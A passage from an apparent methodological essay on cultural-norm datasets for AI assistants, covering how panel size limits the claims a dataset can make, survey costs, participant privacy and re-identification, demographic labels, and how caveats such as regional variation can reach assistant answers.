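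By this rule, CulturalBench's five checkers are enough for the first claim. Re³Culture's panels are large enough for the second, but its questions would need to be about manners. A random sample of 150 people would have a margin of error of about 8 points, but Re³Culture's sample isn't random. The YouGov survey comes closest to what the third claim needs, but it covers preferences between models' replies.

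The right claim also depends on the dataset's purpose. Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of this work should aim at *localisation* (adapting a particular product to a named audience) instead of general cultural competence. They point out that differences in medical knowledge may matter more than nationality for a health chatbot. A builder who knows the users will be visitors to X's capital could recruit only there and label the entries "capital" instead of "X".

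If the right panel is too expensive, the builder can still publish a weaker claim. For example, a builder who asked only three graduates can report that three people checked the entry, but can't make a claim about "70% of adults".

### Cost, privacy and labels

Cost is an obstacle, but not every entry needs a survey. Yao and colleagues paid annotation companies from $15 per participant-hour in China to $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. If a dataset builder wanted 200 people to judge each of 1,000 candidate norms, at 20 seconds per judgment, the work would take 1,111 hours and cost about $17,000 at the Chinese rate or $32,000 at the Japanese one. If a small panel first identified the 100 norms that people dispute, surveying only those would cost a tenth as much. These estimates don't cover probability sampling, and home interviews would cost more.

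Money doesn't always solve the problem either. Prolific had only dozens of annotators in China and Singapore, so Yao and colleagues turned to local companies. A builder working with a small or dispersed community may never reach 100 people, and will then have to settle for the first or second kind of claim.

Detailed records also threaten privacy. With five regions, two genders and four categories each for age, education and religion, there are 640 possible combinations, so many people in a sample of 200 will have a combination that no one else in the sample shares. Thousands of other residents of a large city may share that combination, but in a small religious community it could identify someone who told researchers that they ignore a religious rule. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, let participants decline to answer demographic questions and prohibited attempts to identify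 anyone, but they acknowledge that a risk remains.

Publishing separate totals for region, age and religion, instead of one row per person, reduces the risk that participants will be identified. For a panel of three, even the totals may reveal too much, and the builder may have to report only "three adults from two regions". The builder can share individual answers with researchers who agree to protect them. Participants' safety should come first, even though readers lose some ability to check the dataset.

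Demographic labels may also encourage the stereotypes they are meant to prevent. PRISM let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list suits every country. But the researchers still had to group the answers for analysis, and their "Other" category for ethnicity combined Indigenous people with people who identified as Middle Eastern or Arab, so readers could learn little about either group from a finding about "Other" participants.

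Leaving out the labels wouldn't remove stereotypes from the data, though. Zhou and colleagues argue that statements about a group collected from the web are mostly beliefs that people find worth mentioning. Such beliefs can persist after the facts change. Pittsburgh's image, for example, still reflects its industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education. Without a record of who supplied a statement, a reader can't distinguish an outsider's image of a place from a resident's report.

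Demographic labels do less harm when they describe the sample than when an assistant uses them to guess a user's views. A reader who sees "In the countryside, 57% named the rule" also learns that 43% didn't. Dataset builders can limit the labels to those that matter for the subject. A dataset on table manners may need to record religion, because of dietary rules, but not marital status.

### Caveats that users never see

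People who ask an assistant for advice don't read data statements, and a developer may copy only the rule and the country label into a training set. Dataset builders can make that omission less likely by including the count, the sample and the date in each entry. The assistant can then give a visitor practical advice without the statistics: "In towns, most people expect you to refuse twice. In the countryside, customs vary, so watch what other guests do."

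Putting the evidence in the entry doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. Like the models that Ziaei trained on survey answers, a model trained on 140 answers that name the rule and 60 that don't might state the rule nearly every time. A developer could instead have the assistant look up the entry when a user asks about X, so that the model has the 90% and the 57% in its context as it writes its answer. The developer would still have to test whether the answer mentions the difference between towns and the countryside.
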